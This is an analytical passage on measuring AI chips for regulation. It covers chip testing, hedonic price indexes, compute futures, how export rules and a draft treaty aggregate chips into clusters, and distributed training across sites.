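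The owner or maker should not run the test. A regulator's laboratory could run it, or the rule could use the best result demonstrated by anyone, including customers and rival companies. To make tuning for the test harder, the laboratory can draw the task from a larger set and choose the inputs just before the run. It should also require a stated accuracy and record which number formats the software used, to avoid the argument over emulation that the TOP500 is having.

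The score should also carry a date and a software version, and change only when the regulator publishes a new score. The regulator would then announce a revision to reflect the 40% gain in MLPerf, and owners would have time to comply.

Published speed should remain the rule's default because a company can calculate it before buying anything, and an exporter can calculate it for a chip that does not exist yet. A low test result should not exempt a chip whose published speed is over the limit, since better software may arrive later. A high result, however, can reasonably bring in a chip whose published speed is under the limit. It also seems worth running a much smaller test on every chip model, which would multiply large matrices in each number format for a few minutes and compare the speed with the data sheet. The result would be a poor measure of speed on real work, but it would catch a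 maker whose published figures were too low.

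## Using market prices to weigh chip features

A data sheet lists a chip's speed and memory bandwidth separately, so someone has to decide how to weigh one against the other. Economists derive such weights from what buyers pay. Government statisticians, who face a problem much like the rule drafter's, have done this with computers since the 1980s. They need to work out how much the price of computing has fallen when this year's computer costs the same as last year's but does more.

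### Matched models and hedonic regression

The older method is the matched-model index. A statistician records prices in two periods, drops any product sold in only one of them, and averages the price changes of the rest. Each comparison is between prices of the same unchanged product, so the statistician doesn't have to put a value on quality.

The method works if sellers cut the price of old chips when better ones appear. Suppose a chip sells for $300, and a new one twice as fast comes out at the same price. If the old chip then drops to $150, the index correctly falls by half. If the seller keeps the old chip at $300 until it leaves the market, the index doesn't fall, even though a dollar now buys twice as much speed.

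Hedonic regression brings the new product into the calculation. It estimates how much each feature adds to the price, using many products with different mixtures of features. A simple version for chips is

ln(price) = α + β₁ ln(speed) + β₂ ln(bandwidth) + δ₂D₂ + δ₃D₃ + … + error

Because price, speed and bandwidth are in logarithms, β₁ is roughly the percentage by which the price rises when speed rises by 1% and bandwidth stays the same. Each D is a time dummy, a variable that is 1 for prices from a given year and 0 for all others. D₂ marks the second year, and its coefficient δ₂ is the change in log price from the first year to the second for a chip with the same features. If δ₂ is −0.29, the chip costs e^(−0.29), or about 75%, of what it did in the first year.

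For illustration, suppose β₁ is 0.5 and β₂ is 0.4, and chip B has twice the speed of chip A and 1.5 times the bandwidth. Then

quality ratio = 2^0.5 × 1.5^0.4 = 1.41 × 1.18 = 1.66

If A sold for $20,000 last year, a chip with B's features would have cost about $33,300. B sells for $25,000 this year, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 25%. The regression combines many such comparisons.

Someone drafting AI rules would want the 1.66 rather than the statistician's 25%, because it could serve as an exchange rate between the two chips. The 1.66 is a weighted geometric mean, like one of the composite scores that combine speed and bandwidth, but its weights come from market prices.

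To separate the effect of speed from that of bandwidth, the regression needs chips that differ in one but not the other. Nvidia's H100 and H200 come close, since they have the same arithmetic speed but the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth. If the H200 rented for 15% more (an invented figure), β₂ would be ln(1.15) ÷ ln(1.43), or about 0.39. But the H200 also has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, so the 0.39 would combine the value of faster memory with the value of more memory. Chip features tend to improve together, and a regression on a few chip models can't always separate their effects.

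A drafter would also have to adjust the coefficients before using them to count capacity. In the example they add up to 0.9, so a chip with double the speed and double the bandwidth would count as 2^0.9, or 1.87, while two of the smaller chips would count as 2. An owner could therefore fit 7% more hardware under a limit by buying bigger chips. Rescaling the coefficients to add up to 1 removes this loophole, but the count then no longer quite reflects how much more buyers pay for a bigger chip.

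### How computers got an official price index

In 1967 the economist Gregory Chow applied the method to mainframes, which customers then mostly rented. Chow related monthly rent to multiplication speed, memory size and memory access time, and found that the rent for a machine of constant quality fell by about a fifth a year in the early 1960s. Memory size affected rent much more than multiplication speed did, but a compute limit written in 1965 would probably have counted multiplications.

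The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, ignored such findings for almost two decades and assumed that computer prices did not change. In December 1985 it adopted hedonic indexes developed with IBM, and Rosanne Cole and colleagues published the research behind them in January 1986. For processors, they used speed in millions of instructions per second and memory capacity. Their hedonic indexes fell much faster than a matched-model index of the same machines.

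They also found that old and new technology could sell side by side at different prices for the same performance. Prices of older machines took time to adjust after a better design arrived. A matched-model index misses the gains buyers get from new machines before the old ones get cheaper.

Jack Triplett's 2004 OECD handbook on quality adjustment explains when the choice of method matters. The two approaches give similar answers if the statistician collects prices often and covers most of the market, and if the prices of old products fall to match the better value of new ones. They diverge when products enter or leave the market at prices out of line with the rest. Triplett also wanted the features in a regression to be ones that buyers value and that cost something to provide. A figure on a spec sheet may be only a proxy for such a feature, and can stop being a good one. A chip's 4-bit speed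 was a poor measure of its value for training until developers learned to train in 4 bits.

Ariel Pakes raised a more basic problem in a 2003 study of personal computers. A product's price is its cost plus a markup, and the markup depends on what rivals offer and what customers want. A hedonic coefficient mixes all of these, so there is no reason to expect it to stay the same from year to year, or even to have the sign an engineer would expect. Pakes therefore recommended re-estimating the coefficients in each period.

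That advice suits a price index but is awkward for a legal unit. Suppose the coefficients on speed and bandwidth are 0.8 and 0.2 in one year, and 0.5 and 0.5 two years later because more customers are running models than training them. A thousand Nvidia H20s would go from about 230 H100-equivalents to about 420 without any change to the chips. The coefficients in this example are invented, but the chip figures are real.

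### Why Intel's prices seemed to stop falling

The best-known recent dispute over chip prices is about the Producer Price Index (PPI), the official measure of the prices US producers receive for their goods. In the 2000s, the PPI for microprocessors, the main processors in computers, began to fall much more slowly than it had in the 1990s, which seemed to show that chip progress had slowed sharply.

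Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, traced much of the change to Intel's pricing. Intel dominated the market and had once cut a chip's list price repeatedly as faster chips came out. During the 2000s its list prices became much stickier. A new chip would arrive at about the same price as an older, slower one, whose price then stayed the same. Because the PPI used matched models, it registered almost no price decline.

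Using the same list prices in an ordinary hedonic regression would not have fully solved the problem. In the example with the $300 chips, suppose the old chip stays on the list at $300 beside the new one, and price would normally rise in proportion to speed. The new chip's price per unit of speed is half that of the old chip, which has not changed. A regression that gives both chips equal weight would show a fall of about 29%, although anyone who buys the new chip pays 50% less per unit of speed. Few customers may be paying $300 for the old chip, since large buyers can negotiate discounts that never appear on a list.

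Byrne and colleagues relied on prices from early in each chip's life, when list prices were more likely to resemble what customers paid. They also measured quality by scores on the SPEC benchmarks instead of by features such as clock speed. A regression based on clock speed would have missed most of the later performance gains, because clock speeds had almost stopped rising by the mid-2000s while designers kept adding processor cores and getting more work out of each cycle.

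The resulting index stayed close to the PPI through 2004, while Intel was still cutting prices in the old way, and then the two diverged. In the 2015 working-paper version, Byrne and colleagues estimated that prices fell by an average of 43% a year between 2008 and 2013, compared with 8% a year in the PPI. Over five years, a 43% annual fall reduces the price of a given level of performance to 6% of its starting value, while an 8% fall reduces it to 66%. The two methods therefore differ elevenfold after five years, and many laws go about that long without amendment.

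Not everyone accepts such a large correction. A hedonic index of Intel desktop chips that used very detailed features and both retail and list prices showed a marked slowdown in the same decade. How quality is measured and which prices are trusted can evidently matter more than the regression itself.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the PPI, changed its method. Sawyer and So, in *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors*, observed that the index had slowed at the same time as a major manufacturer changed its pricing, and concluded that matched models were no longer enough. BLS began using hedonic estimates for desktop microprocessors with the data for January 2018, according to its *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes*.

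When a product changes, the Bureau of Labor Statistics usually asks the producer how much the change cost to make and subtracts that from the difference in price. The bureau explains that hedonic estimates are an alternative when producers can't or won't provide the figure. Suppose a $330 chip replaces a $300 one, and a hedonic regression values the better features at $90. The new chip would have cost $390 at the old prices, so the index records a fall of about 15% rather than a rise of 10%.

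The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has small samples because few companies make microprocessors and each sells a limited range. With so little data, a regression with time dummies and the same feature weights in both periods gives steadier results than more flexible methods, but it can be more biased. The bureau's *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* describes a further revision from January 2024, which added a term to correct for bias in the estimates for desktop, notebook and server chips. BLS has decades of experience and the legal standing to collect prices, but it still needed several years to adapt to one company's new pricing policy.

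### Price data for AI chips

Nobody seems to have published a hedonic index of AI chips. The closest work divides one feature at a time by price. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* gives bandwidth per dollar for 68 Nvidia data-centre chips, and the figures vary about twelvefold. Chips with high-bandwidth memory average 0.12 gigabytes per second per dollar, about twice the average for chips with ordinary graphics memory. This doesn't show that high-bandwidth memory is cheap, because the calculation divides each feature by the price of the whole chip. It therefore can't separate what buyers pay for bandwidth from what they pay for arithmetic.

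Economists have done more work on rented computing. *The Price of Intelligence*, an August 2026 working paper on the price of AI services, reviews the main attempts. Economists have used Amazon's cloud prices to build hedonic indexes for computing and database services, and in 2023 Sawyer and O'Bryan estimated time-dummy models for the cloud services producer price index (PPI). In 2018, Coyle and Nguyen had too few observations for a regression, so they calculated Amazon's prices per "EC2 compute unit". *The Price of Intelligence* describes this as a unit of performance. Amazon had defined it by reference to a 2007 server processor, much as the draft treaty defines its unit by reference to the H100. Amazon later advertised its machines by their number of virtual processors instead.

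Price indexes for AI models also reflect better algorithms, which a hardware unit leaves out. *The Price of Intelligence* cites an OECD index, adjusted for the models' quality, that fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, partly because algorithms improved.

Asking prices for servers at least allow a rough check on the units in current rules. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives median asking prices for air-cooled servers with eight Nvidia chips:

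| Server | Price per chip | Relative to a new H100 |
|---|---|---|
| H100, refurbished | $30,750 | 0.76 |
| H100, new | $40,555 | 1.00 |
| B300, new | $68,035 | 1.68 |

The B300 in this kind of server has about 2.3 times the H100's 16-bit speed, 2.4 times its memory bandwidth and more than three times its TPP, but by price it is worth only 1.68 H100s. This is partly because both servers contain similar processors, cases and power supplies, whose cost pulls the ratio towards one. The B300 is probably also better value, as new chips usually are until older ones get cheaper. The B300 is worth 2.2 refurbished H100s, even though a refurbished H100 does the same work as a new one. A regression could include a variable for used equipment, but someone would have to decide whether a new or refurbished H100 was the standard.

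### What the futures market counts as one unit

Exchanges are also trying to define a standard unit of AI computing, and their customers' money depends on how they define it. A futures contract fixes a price now for something that changes hands later. With cash settlement, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and a published index, and nobody delivers any computing.

CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets each contract at 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for an average month. A company that expects to rent 100 H100s for a month could buy 100 contracts. If the index then rose by 50 cents an hour, each contract would pay $365, offsetting the higher rent.

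CME, a large US exchange operator, planned separate contracts for the H100 and the B200. Both follow indexes of hourly on-demand prices at "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in GPUs, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. Neither contract sets a conversion rate between the two chips. The table compares these contracts with other designs. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft.

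| Index or contract | Standard unit | Whose prices count | Conversion between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME Group | 730 hours of an H100, or of a B200 | Neoclouds, on demand | None |
| CF Benchmarks (draft) | One hour of one H100 SXM | GPU clouds and marketplaces, on demand, without hyperscalers | None |
| SemiAnalysis | One hour of an A100, H100 or B200 | Hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces, plus surveys of contract prices | None |
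| Standardized Compute Unit | One hour of an H100 at 16 bits | – | Preset coefficients |

The source for the last row is *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), which associates the unit with CME's May announcement, but CME's August specification uses plain GPU-hours. A competing plan from Nodal Exchange and the data firm Compute Desk would cover Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chip generations.

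Even a unit as narrow as one hour of one named chip needs further rules. The draft methodology in CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) removes duplicate listings and caps each provider's weight at 25%. If a provider's average price jumps by more than a third between hourly readings, the index drops that provider until its price is close to the others' again. The index divides the price of a multi-chip server by its number of chips, so an H100 with fast links to seven others counts the same as one on its own. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* uses an average designed not to jump when the mix of quotes changes, which is the matched-model problem known from older markets.

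Dina (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that identical chips in different clusters deliver different amounts of output, so a contract on the rental price can fail to protect a buyer who cares about output. In August the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, took the preliminary view in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) that computing may not yet be standardised or interchangeable enough for a commodity market. Prices vary with the provider, the region and the type of contract, and most of the value is in private agreements. The CFTC asked what "quality or grade adjustments" would make units from different producers interchangeable.

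Grain exchanges have long made such adjustments by letting a seller deliver a better or worse grade than the standard one at a fixed premium or discount. But sellers then deliver whichever grade the fixed terms overvalue. Suppose a compute contract with physical delivery counted one B200-hour as 2.5 H100-hours, while B200s rented for only twice as much as H100s. A seller who owed 2,500 H100-hours could deliver 1,000 B200-hours and save a fifth of the cost. A legal limit creates the opposite incentive, so a company will buy whichever chip the unit undervalues.

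CME had hoped to start trading on 5 October, but Campbell reported in September, in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, that it would not have approval in time. The CFTC received more than 100 responses to its request (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026). Its review of two rental futures was due to run until 9 November, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). The Hyperliquid filing also proposed contracts on the price of tokens that AI models produce. These would avoid comparing chips, but they would have to specify which model produced the tokens.

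So the people with the most direct commercial interest in a standard unit have mostly declined to convert between chips, partly because separate contracts are easy to list. A regulator has to convert, because applying a limit to a data centre with three kinds of chip means adding them up.

### Can a regulator use the weights?

A regulator could run a hedonic regression, which estimates how much each chip feature adds to the price, and use the coefficients as weights in a compute unit. But many factors that affect chip prices are unrelated to what a chip can compute.

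Scarcity is the most obvious reason a chip's price can change when the chip itself doesn't. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen by about 40%, though the chip had not changed since 2022. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) says that the H100's purchase price rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 during the 2023 shortage. If the price of the older A100 had stayed the same, an H100 would have been worth 60% more A100s within months.

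Market power has a similar effect. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on microprocessors shrank substantially in the 1990s, so part of the fall in prices came from lower profit margins, not better technology. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel later warned against inferring the pace of technological progress from chip prices, even over fairly long periods. Nvidia has more than 80% of the AI chip market, according to an estimate in *AI Token Futures Market*, and can charge more for one feature than another.

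Software lock-in also raises prices. Many developers have written their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and will pay extra to avoid rewriting it, though a well-funded developer willing to rewrite its code gets the full speed of the cheaper chip. A statistician can add a dummy variable for each maker to remove the lock-in premium, but the dummy will also absorb real hardware differences between makers that the other variables miss.

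Export rules affect the chip prices that officials might use to write later rules. The H20's price in China depended on export limits that kept better chips out. If officials used that price to weigh memory bandwidth, the weight would partly reflect their own earlier rule. The 25% US tariff on chips like the H200 could also distort the weights. If sellers passed the tariff on to buyers, the H200 would look up to 25% more valuable relative to the untaxed H100.

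The most serious objection is that even in a perfectly competitive market with no shortages, prices reflect what the typical buyer wants, while a safety rule is about what a few unusual buyers could do. If most customers run chatbots, bandwidth will command a high price, even if the rule is meant to limit training. Physics laboratories will pay for 64-bit arithmetic that AI developers hardly use. The hourly rate for a chip also doesn't distinguish between uses. *Agora* (2025) found that one workload can use up to 45 times as much of a particular resource as another billed at the same rate on the same hardware.

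Some of this does not affect the weights, because the time dummies absorb anything that raises the price of every chip by the same percentage. The ratio of two coefficients shows how buyers trade one feature for another. With the illustrative values of 0.5 for speed and 0.4 for bandwidth, a chip with 10% more bandwidth and 7% less speed would sell for about the same price as the original. An engineer can use the roofline model to calculate which features ought to substitute for each other in a given job, and prices are evidence of whether customers agree, given the mix of jobs they actually run.

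Prices can also show how much a limit reduces a chip's value to buyers. A discount on the A800 relative to the A100 would have indicated how much customers minded its slower links. The comparison needs a market where both chips are freely on sale, since Chinese buyers had little choice. If the A800 sold for 98% of the A100's price in such a market, the limit on links would be restricting something most buyers could do without.

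A regulator could use only prices from large, long-term contracts like those frontier developers sign, which would better reflect what the buyers it cares about pay. The CFTC finds these private agreements hard to observe, so a government would have to require companies to disclose them. Even then, it might have only a handful of chip models to compare.

The objections are strong enough to keep market weights out of a legal definition. A shortage should not change whether a company complies, and a dominant seller such as Nvidia should not be able to move a legal limit by changing its prices. The regression is more useful as a check on a unit that engineers have built from speed, bandwidth and other physical features. Each year the regulator could compare every chip's price with the price predicted from its official score, after allowing for age, maker and contract length. If an H20 counted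 as 0.15 of an H100 but sold for half the H100's price when both were freely available, it would be a good candidate for a laboratory test.

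## Adding chips into clusters and national totals

Most compute limits apply to many chips at once, so someone has to add up the chips' scores. The same hardware can give very different totals depending on how a rule counts it. If a company has 500 H100s in each of two data centres, a rule could count one cluster of 1,000, two clusters of 500, or only the chips rented by customers of a certain nationality. A drafter has to settle which chips count, how closely they must be connected and what period the total covers. There is also a case for discounting the total, because chips that work together lose time exchanging data.

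### Five definitions

The US export rules of October 2022 defined a supercomputer by the computing speed it fits into a given volume. President Biden's 2023 order used a temporary definition of a cluster for its reporting requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, set one limit for countries and another for small buyers. The table compares these three with the draft treaty on superintelligence and the US rule of 19 November 2026.

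| Text | Limit | What counts | How the chips must be joined | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer definition, 2022 | 100 petaflop/s at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits | Theoretical capacity of one system | Inside 41,600 cubic feet | Any moment |
| Executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10^20 operations per second, integer or floating-point | Theoretical maximum capacity for training AI | In one data centre, with links over 100 Gbit/s | Any moment |
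| AI Diffusion Rule, country | 790,000,000 TPP | Licensed chips above the main export threshold | In the same country | Installed total, 2025 to 2027 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, small buyer | 26,900,000 TPP | Chips above the same threshold, shipped without a licence | Under the same ultimate parent company | Calendar year |
| Draft treaty | 253,440 TPP (16 H100-equivalents) | All AI chips | In one place, or with links over 25 Gbit/s in total, or sharing workloads | Any moment |
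| US remote-access rule, 2026 | 12,000,000 TPP | Computing provided to companies based in China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau | In one data centre or several "linked" ones | No stated duration |

The next table converts the limits into approximate chip counts, using each text's own counting method. For the executive order, it uses the fastest dense format.

| Limit | H100 | B300 | Rubin |
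|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer definition | 1,500 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Executive order | 50,500 | 6,700 | 2,900 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, country | 49,900 | 13,200 | 5,600 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, small buyer | 1,700 | 450 | 190 |
| Draft treaty | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| US remote-access rule | 757 | 200 | 85 |

From the H100 to Rubin, the number of chips a cluster can have before reaching the threshold falls almost eighteenfold under the executive order and about ninefold under the limits set in TPP. It hardly changes under the 2022 supercomputer definition, because Nvidia has improved 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic much less than the shorter formats. A Rubin system just below that definition's threshold has about four times the 16-bit speed of an H100 system just below it. If a regulator accepted Nvidia's emulated 64-bit figure for Rubin, 500 chips would be enough to qualify as a supercomputer.

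The AI Diffusion Rule's numbers look like round quantities of H100s that officials converted into TPP. The small buyer's limit works out to 1,700 H100s, and the country limit to nearly 50,000. Because the limits are written in TPP, they also fix how many H100s each later chip counts as, whether or not anyone intended that.

The number of chips allowed under the November 2026 limit also depends on the format. A data centre exceeds the limit with its 86th Rubin by the highest dense score for training. It would do so with its 188th if officials used the 16-bit score, or its 61st if they used Nvidia's separate 4-bit figure for running models. A full rack of 72 Rubins would stay under the limit at 10,080,000 TPP if the exporter had to use the 4-bit training figure, but exceed it at 14,400,000 with the 4-bit figure for running models.

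### Which chips enter the sum

The AI Diffusion Rule counted only chips that were individually above the main export threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) made this explicit for small buyers, whose totals included only the TPP of chips that reached the threshold. Nvidia's H20 falls below it, so 100,000 H20s would have added nothing to a buyer's or a country's total. Together, those H20s have 237 million TPP, or 30% of the country limit. They also have more than twice the memory bandwidth of the 50,000 H100s that would have used up the entire limit.

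The draft treaty has the opposite problem because its definition of AI chips includes NPUs, the small AI processors in new laptops, and sets no minimum speed. Microsoft's Copilot+ PCs need an NPU that can perform at least 40 trillion operations per second, which at 8 bits is 320 TPP. About 800 such laptops in one office building would exceed the treaty's limit, even if nobody had connected them. An AI chip must also be "designed primarily for AI computations", which may exclude a laptop's processor, but 48 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards would raise the same issue.

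A minimum score per chip is a sensible way to leave out laptops. It should be far below the score at which a single chip needs a licence. Otherwise, a maker can produce chips just under the minimum and sell any number of them.

### How closely the chips must be joined

The 41,600 cubic feet in the 2022 definition comes from a floor plan of 400 racks, each four feet wide, four feet deep and 6.5 feet high. The volume can include adjacent floors and the empty space between racks. The limit was presumably meant to distinguish one machine from computers scattered around a campus, but chips have become so dense that it now does little to distinguish them. About 35 racks with 72 B300s each reach the 32-bit limit, and they need less than a tenth of the volume. An owner could avoid the definition by spreading the racks out and using longer cables.

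The executive order instead treated machines in a single data centre as one cluster if they were "transitively connected" at over 100 Gbit/s. If machine A had a fast link to B and B had one to C, all three belonged to the same cluster. But the order did not specify whether the threshold applied to each link or to a machine's total bandwidth. A server with eight links of exactly 100 Gbit/s would exceed it only if the links were added together.

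The draft treaty avoids that ambiguity by adding up the bandwidth between all the servers. Three servers with a 10 Gbit/s link between each pair have 30 Gbit/s in total and count as networked. The treaty also treats chips as one cluster if they are merely in the same place, which is easy to inspect but causes problems in shared buildings. Three unrelated companies could each rent space for one server with eight H100s in the same data centre, and their 24 chips would form a covered cluster that no single company owns.

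The November 2026 rule treats data centres as linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It has no distance or bandwidth test, at least in law firms' accounts. Large cloud companies routinely do all three for reliability, so most of their sites might count as one. An operator could also argue that its sites fall outside the definition because they share work but don't replicate data. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the aggregation method to be key issues in public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

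That broad definition stays manageable because the limit applies to computing for particular customers, not to everything the operator owns. But the total counted against the limit depends on whether the operator adds those customers together. Suppose ten Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre. Each has about 1.6 million TPP, far under the limit, while the ten together have 15.8 million. In its preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers both to computing for "an entity" and to computing for "companies", and a drafter borrowing this design should choose one.

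### Over what period

The small buyer's limit in the AI Diffusion Rule applied to each calendar year's imports, so a buyer could have imported 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 a few weeks later. After three years it could have owned 5,100 without a licence. The country limit applied to the total stock of chips, so it had to allow for chips that stopped working. The Bureau decided to subtract chips that were lost, damaged, relocated or resold, or that failed. Including resale is strange, because a chip sold to another company in the same city still adds to the country's computing capacity.

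A rule about rented computing needs a time period even more, since a customer can rent more chips for less time. Renting 7,500 H100s for five weeks provides about as many operations as renting 750 for a year, but the first customer is far over the November limit and the second is under it. That makes sense if the aim is to stop fast training runs, but the second customer could renew indefinitely. The rule should also state whether "access" means the most chips a customer could use at once or the number it typically uses. A customer that uses 500 H100s on average might be entitled to use 2,000.

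### Whether to discount for imperfect scaling

None of the five definitions reduces the total for time lost to communication. The treaty refers to "effective" capacity, but defines it as the plain sum of the chips' scores. The loss can be seen in Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, where utilisation was 43% on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384, so doubling the chips made training about 1.9 times as fast.

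A discount would still be a bad idea for most rules. Better software can recover much of the loss, and the official size of a cluster would then be too low. The loss also depends on the job. Separate servers can answer separate users with almost no communication between servers, so a discount that suits training would understate how many copies of a model the cluster can run. A legislator who wants to allow for the typical loss can instead set the threshold a little higher.

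### Quotas for whole countries

A national total doesn't require a test of how chips are connected, but it has to cover every use of them. The Bureau wanted one in January 2025 because chips and models could leak from countries with weak controls, and Chinese companies had already bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Eighteen allies were largely exempt, while countries under US arms embargoes stayed under the existing, stricter rules. Every other country, including Switzerland and India, got the same limit of 790 million TPP, which the Bureau could double for governments that gave security assurances.

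Purchases under the small-buyer exception and purchases by companies that passed a security review did not count toward the national allocation, so a country's total computing could exceed it. Each reviewed company had its own allowance in each country, which began at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rose to 5,064 million, or about 320,000 H100s, in 2027. At the 2027 level, two such companies could together have installed almost thirteen times the national allocation.

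The Bureau said it had forecast how large the clusters for training the most advanced models would become, and set the allowances about twelve months behind. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the aim as keeping these countries at least a generation behind the frontier. The Bureau's forecast seems to have been in the right range. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes an industry now building clusters of more than 100,000 chips. A cluster of 100,000 B300s would have 6 billion TPP, 40% more than a reviewed company's allowance for the end of 2026.

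Industry disliked nearly all of this. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) called the rule "poorly calibrated" and rejected the Bureau's claim that the rule would affect only the riskiest uses. The association mainly objected that quotas applied to mainstream products regardless of how buyers used them or how large their clusters were, and that they reached consumer products and older chips. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* argued that the design favoured Google, Microsoft and Amazon over foreign cloud companies and smaller rivals. European officials worried about access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

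The association had a point about cluster size. Fifty thousand licensed H100s in one building can train a large model in weeks. The same number divided among 20 companies that each run their own services mostly can't, yet either arrangement would have used up a country's quota. The Bureau could answer that chips can be moved. A government that approves 20 separate purchases can't easily tell whether the chips have ended up in one place. That is perhaps also why the small-buyer exception applied to the ultimate parent company rather than to each subsidiary.

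The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally replaced it. The new rule limits who uses the computing more than where the chips are. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, it narrows the Bureau's position since 2009 that renting out computing is not an export. The Bureau says the limit applies at a level of computing that can train or run advanced models. The Bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see, because it considers them a smaller threat.

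In January 2025 the same Bureau described up to 26.9 million TPP a year as a low amount that posed no significant security risk. Less than two years later, 12 million was "significant". The two limits are consistent because they cover different customers, and companies based in China could never use the earlier exception. But the difference between them shows that the technology does little to determine where such limits are set.

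### Limits set as a share

Some caps are set as percentages, which don't become stricter or looser merely because all chips get faster. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a reviewed American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the group of allies.

A limit based on total TPP can still change in meaning if exports and domestic sales consist of different chips. A January 2026 condition on sales to China limits the total TPP of exported AI chips to 50% of the TPP shipped to US customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Suppose a maker sells 1,000 Rubins in the United States, with 140 million TPP. It could then export 70 million TPP, or about 4,400 H200s. Those H200s would have around 9% more 16-bit speed than the 1,000 Rubins, so the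 50% limit would let exports match US sales in that format. Comparing exports of each chip model only with US sales of the same model would avoid the problem.

### Training across distant sites

Definitions based on location or link speed depend on the assumption that a large training run needs its chips close together. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different text and average their proposed changes to the weights after every step. For a model with 72 billion weights stored at 16 bits each, each group must send about 144 billion bytes per step. That takes 12 seconds at 100 Gbit/s, and 38 minutes at 0.5 Gbit/s, a good household connection.

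In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that needs far less communication:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its own copy for perhaps 100 to 500 steps without contacting the others.
3. Each sends only the difference between its starting weights and its new ones.
4. The sites average these differences, update the shared model and begin again.

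Exchanging data every 100 steps cuts the traffic a hundredfold. Sending each number in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts it another fourfold. These savings come with some loss of quality, which tends to grow with the number of sites.

The company Prime Intellect used this approach in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 servers, each with eight H100s, across three continents. In 2026 Google DeepMind used a more fault-tolerant version to train a model across four US regions. The largest such run over ordinary internet connections is probably Covenant-72B, also from 2026, in which each volunteer typically contributed eight B200s.

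| Model | Weights | Training text | Link speed (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 0.5 to 4 |
| Google DeepMind's four-region run | 12 billion | – | 2 to 5 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | about 0.5 down, 0.1 up |

These are small runs by the standards of leading companies. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, an eightieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier. But slow links wasted little of the hardware's time. INTELLECT-1's chips spent 83% of their time computing when the servers were on three continents, and 96% when all were in the United States.

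Companies with their own fibre can join sites much more closely. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across several data centres. Shilov reports that limits on power and cooling are now pushing the biggest clusters beyond single buildings, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to connect them. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial product that lets customers use two data centres 83 kilometres apart as one logical cluster. Light takes about 0.4 milliseconds to travel that distance in fibre, which hardly matters when a training step takes seconds.

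The executive order's definition would not have counted any of these as a single cluster, because it was limited to a "single datacenter." That phrase still fairly described most large runs at the time, but under it WhiteFibre's customers would have had two clusters no matter how much bandwidth connected the two sites.

Lowering the bandwidth threshold doesn't solve this. The link speed a site needs is the number of bits in each exchange divided by the time available to send them. For a model with a trillion weights, sent at 8 bits each, one exchange is 8 × 10^12 bits. If the sites exchange data every half hour and keep computing in the meantime, they need about 4.4 Gbit/s, well under the treaty's 25 Gbit/s. Further compression would reduce that figure. A threshold low enough to cover such a link would also cover most office internet connections.

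Memory is a better obstacle, at least for now. In the basic form of DiLoCo, every site holds a full copy of the model, and training commonly needs about 16 bytes per weight. A site at the treaty's limit of 16 H100s, or 253,440 TPP, has 1.28 trillion bytes of memory, enough for at most 80 billion weights. Eight B200s can hold a model the size of Covenant-72B, but they have 320,000 TPP and would exceed the limit. However, this obstacle depends on the unit used to set the limit. If the unit is TPP, an owner could install 107 H20s without exceeding the limit and have enough memory for about 640 billion weights.

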